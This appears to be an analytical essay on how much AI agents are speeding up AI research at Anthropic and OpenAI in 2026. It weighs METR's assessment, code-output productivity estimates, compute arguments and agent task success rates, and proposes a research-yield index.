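Cunningham and Shetty suggest that AI agents are good at improving existing approaches and worse at finding very different ones. If so, adding agents would exhaust the current approach faster without helping much to find the next one. Companies also have little reason to explore very different approaches while existing methods still produce gains. A slowdown would change that, and could lead many more researchers to look for new approaches.

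## What evaluators and companies report from inside AI labs

AI companies know much more than outsiders about the effort behind their research, and in autumn 2026 two of them disclosed part of it. Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and AI probably accounts for a large share of the speedup. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, but people still supply most of the main ideas. Neither company has published how much progress it gets per unit of total research effort, which we would need to know to tell whether AI research is still at an early stage of the S-curve or is being driven by funding.

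### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They published their findings on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff numbers, employee surveys and records of its spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Three of the unreleased models had finished training only between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

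METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the central result that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment, which is more cautious, is that the current pace for well-specified tasks is about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

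The result depends heavily on which models and tests are included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than that because it includes newer, unreleased models.

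The 1.4 figure is the most relevant of these for AI research as a whole. A company that starts behind its competitors can speed up by catching up with them, and Ramez Naam thinks this explains much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 20% higher than METR measured, the acceleration would be about 1.6 instead of 1.9.

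Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. Its staff still disagree about how to interpret the data.

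### Why training compute cannot explain the speed-up

Training compute was growing long before October 2025, so it already contributed to the earlier pace. It could explain an acceleration only if it had started to grow faster. METR, which had Anthropic's figures for each area of training, is confident that faster compute growth was not the cause.

As a rough calculation, suppose Anthropic's training compute was growing fivefold a year, the usual rate for leading models, while better methods tripled efficiency each year. Effective compute would then grow fifteenfold a year. Doubling that pace means growing fifteenfold twice in one year, or 225-fold. If methods kept improving threefold, training compute would have to grow 75-fold. If methods had already been improving tenfold a year, the same calculation would require training compute to grow 250-fold. METR would almost certainly have noticed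 a jump of either size.

This rules out only the computing power used for training. Companies also use chips to test ideas, and faster growth in that use could have contributed.

### The 80% estimate

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since.

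The guess comes partly from a process of elimination. METR had expected diminishing returns to prevent a large acceleration unless some input other than training compute grew remarkably fast, and the use of AI agents grew that fast. Interviews and surveys were also consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. Employees told METR that AI mainly helped people work faster and did little research entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

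The most dramatic numbers come from informal Slack polls in October, in which Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and question framing.

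People can also mistake a slowdown for a speedup. In a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Part of that error may have come from inexperience with AI, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff. But even accurate reports of speed can overstate the gain in value. In a later METR survey (2026), technical workers reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work.

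METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration, and saw no evidence that a shortage of new methods, data, or computing power for training or experiments would hold Anthropic back significantly in the next 12 months. That counts against progress levelling off soon. But METR's view of these limits changed several times as it received more data, and it is not confident in its current view.

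### What eight times as much code is worth

Researchers can estimate productivity from code output without asking people how productive they feel. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, worked out what this increase implies about research output.

Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time on code before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, if code output rises by a factor $M$ and coding took a share $\beta$ of researchers' time, their total output rises by

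$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

This model assumes that code can partly stand in for other research work. The result hardly changes if it is a better or worse substitute:

| How well code replaces other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
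| Well | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other research tasks, researchers respond to faster coding by moving their time to those tasks. Producing eight times as much code would then require an enormous coding speed-up, which would free up a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up explains the same output. The two effects almost cancel out.

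Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code more than important code. Kwa settles on about 2.5 but notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Anthropic itself says that eightfold almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. For example, AI may write longer code for the same job. If it writes 1.83 times as much as a person would, which is Kwa's rough central estimate from METR's 2025 experiment, the gain in output drops to about twofold. Researchers also use AI to write software they would not have bothered to write by hand, and they may spend more time coding because it has become more fun.

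In April, Anthropic had said that AI was still far from doubling its overall pace of progress. Kwa's estimate is compatible with that, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which $L$ is research labour, including AI, and $C$ is computing power for research:

$$\text{pace of progress in methods} \propto L^{0.55}\, C^{0.45}$$

Making researchers 2.83 times as productive would then raise the pace only 1.77-fold. Doubling it through labour alone would require a 3.5-fold gain.

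### Computing power for experiments

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the same formula to dispute METR's 80%. It argues that researchers who produce more ideas need more computing power to test them, so a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Accounting for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%.

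METR's figures fit this argument well. AECI scores reflect both training compute and methods, and by central estimates for the industry, training compute accounts for about 41–59% of progress. If compute's contribution did not change, Anthropic's methods had to improve 2.5 to 3.2 times as fast as before to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, labour alone could achieve this only if researchers became 5 to 8 times as productive. If computing power for experiments grew in step with labour, a gain of 2.5 to 3.2 times would be enough, which is close to Kwa's estimate. Labour would then account for 55% of the faster progress in methods. If that split applied to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, labour would account for 44% of the whole acceleration.

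This calculation is inconclusive because the exponents are rough and the industry's averages may not fit Anthropic. The two sides may also be assigning credit differently. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had given it more ideas to test, then AI caused the purchase, but Anthropic still had to pay for it. The funding-driven reading depends on the payment rather than the reason for it, because a funding crash would end such purchases.

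### OpenAI's records of its agents

OpenAI has published less about its models' overall progress than METR did about Anthropic's, but more about agents' daily work. Between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI explained in September that an AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded and estimates how long a person would have needed.

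Agents' success rates varied widely with the type of work: 79% on tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% on those that involved launching one, and 25% on writing the code that runs finished models for users. In the first half of the year, people had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Agents have also become a major expense. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. For the top tenth of users, the October figure was at least $23,000. A Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that daily agent work per researcher grew from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 eight-hour days.

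The pace of progress has not grown nearly as fast. According to the same report, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for leading models since late 2024. The two figures cover different models and periods, so the comparison is loose, but it shows no sign of a doubling.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. By Greenblatt's formula, losing that many people would slow progress by about 24%, and losing that much computing power would slow it by about 15%. If staff considered these trades fair, the agents were making research about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. That speedup is well below METR's estimate for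 Anthropic, but it would understate AI's total effect if staff assumed they could fall back on older agents.

Researchers who worked on post-training and safety for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra credited people with all the main ideas. Some who worked on pretraining said they had developed ideas with an agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ones. Staff still thought they were better than AI at choosing what to work on, but one doubted that this would last long.

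### Naam on benchmarks and real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that data like OpenAI's show AI is far less capable and improving far more slowly than benchmarks suggest. Naam calculates that time horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long on benchmarks as on real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as on real work at Google.

Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam notes that an expert who knows the work could be up to 10 times as fast, which would reduce the gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to about threefold. A constant gap also does not affect the growth rate.

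Naam's more important claim is that the gap at 80% success widened between June and October. But the picture is different at 50% success. The table fits METR's success curve to OpenAI's published rates, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
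| Implied time horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied time horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the time horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. At 80% success, it barely changed. Agents became much better at long tasks but still failed at some short ones. With only two points for each curve, the exact lengths are uncertain, especially at 80%, but the October figure matches Naam's own estimate of 16 minutes.

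Some short tasks may fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as unclear instructions or broken tools. If one task in ten were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusts for this and says it does not change the conclusions much. OpenAI adds that researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If they now delegate harder work, the success rates understate progress.

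The best reply to Naam is that agents can speed up research without finishing tasks alone. Anthropic's employees said most of the benefit came from assistance, which a count of unaided successes leaves out. Naam's data are good evidence that AI cannot yet replace researchers, but much weaker evidence of how much it speeds up their work.

### When money buys research labour

Until recently, companies could increase research effort only by hiring people or giving them more computing power for experiments. Now they can also buy labour from AI agents, and can multiply the amount they buy within months. Output per researcher can therefore rise while output per dollar falls.

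If a researcher costs $2,000 a day, adding $2,400 of agent work brings the total to $4,400, so output has to rise 2.2-fold for each dollar to yield as much as before. If output per researcher only doubles, output per dollar falls by 9%. With $23,000 of agent work, output would have to rise 12.5-fold. These figures overstate the required gains, because list prices are probably higher than what OpenAI pays to run its own models, and because experiments already made research expensive. If each researcher also used $10,000 of computing power a day, the median $2,400 of agent work would have to raise output by only 20%.

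Anthropic's acceleration could therefore fit either the early-stage or the funding-driven reading. It fits the first if progress grew at least as fast as total effort, including the agents' work, and the second if Anthropic more than doubled that effort to double its pace. Counting only staff would show productivity rising in both cases.

Anthropic's acceleration is evidence against the view that breakthroughs are slowing. But if people supply most of the large ideas and agents mainly produce small improvements, test scores could rise faster even as breakthroughs became rarer. Progress would then slow once agents had used up the small improvements that each breakthrough makes possible.

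AI labour also makes a funding plateau less damaging, because the price of a given level of AI ability keeps falling and a fixed budget buys more work each year. But falling prices make output per dollar an imperfect test, because it can rise even if each hour of the agents' work produces less.

A better measure would divide progress in methods by the total quantity of research effort:

$$\text{yield} = \frac{\text{doublings of algorithmic efficiency per year}}{\text{staff time} + \text{computing power for experiments} + \text{agent work}}$$

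To total its research inputs, a company would have to weight each one by how much it contributes to research. If progress is not slowing, steady or rising progress per unit of input would support the view that AI research is still at an early stage, while a falling rate would support the view that funding is driving the gains.

The hardest part is deciding how much an hour of agent work is worth, since an agent that fails for eight hours has contributed little. The random trials that Cunningham and colleagues suggest for staff and computing power could help if companies also varied teams' agent budgets. Most of the other figures already exist. Anthropic gave METR its staff numbers, its spending on agents over time and the history of its algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic could publish the yield as an index, with October 2025 set to 100, without revealing its budgets or methods.
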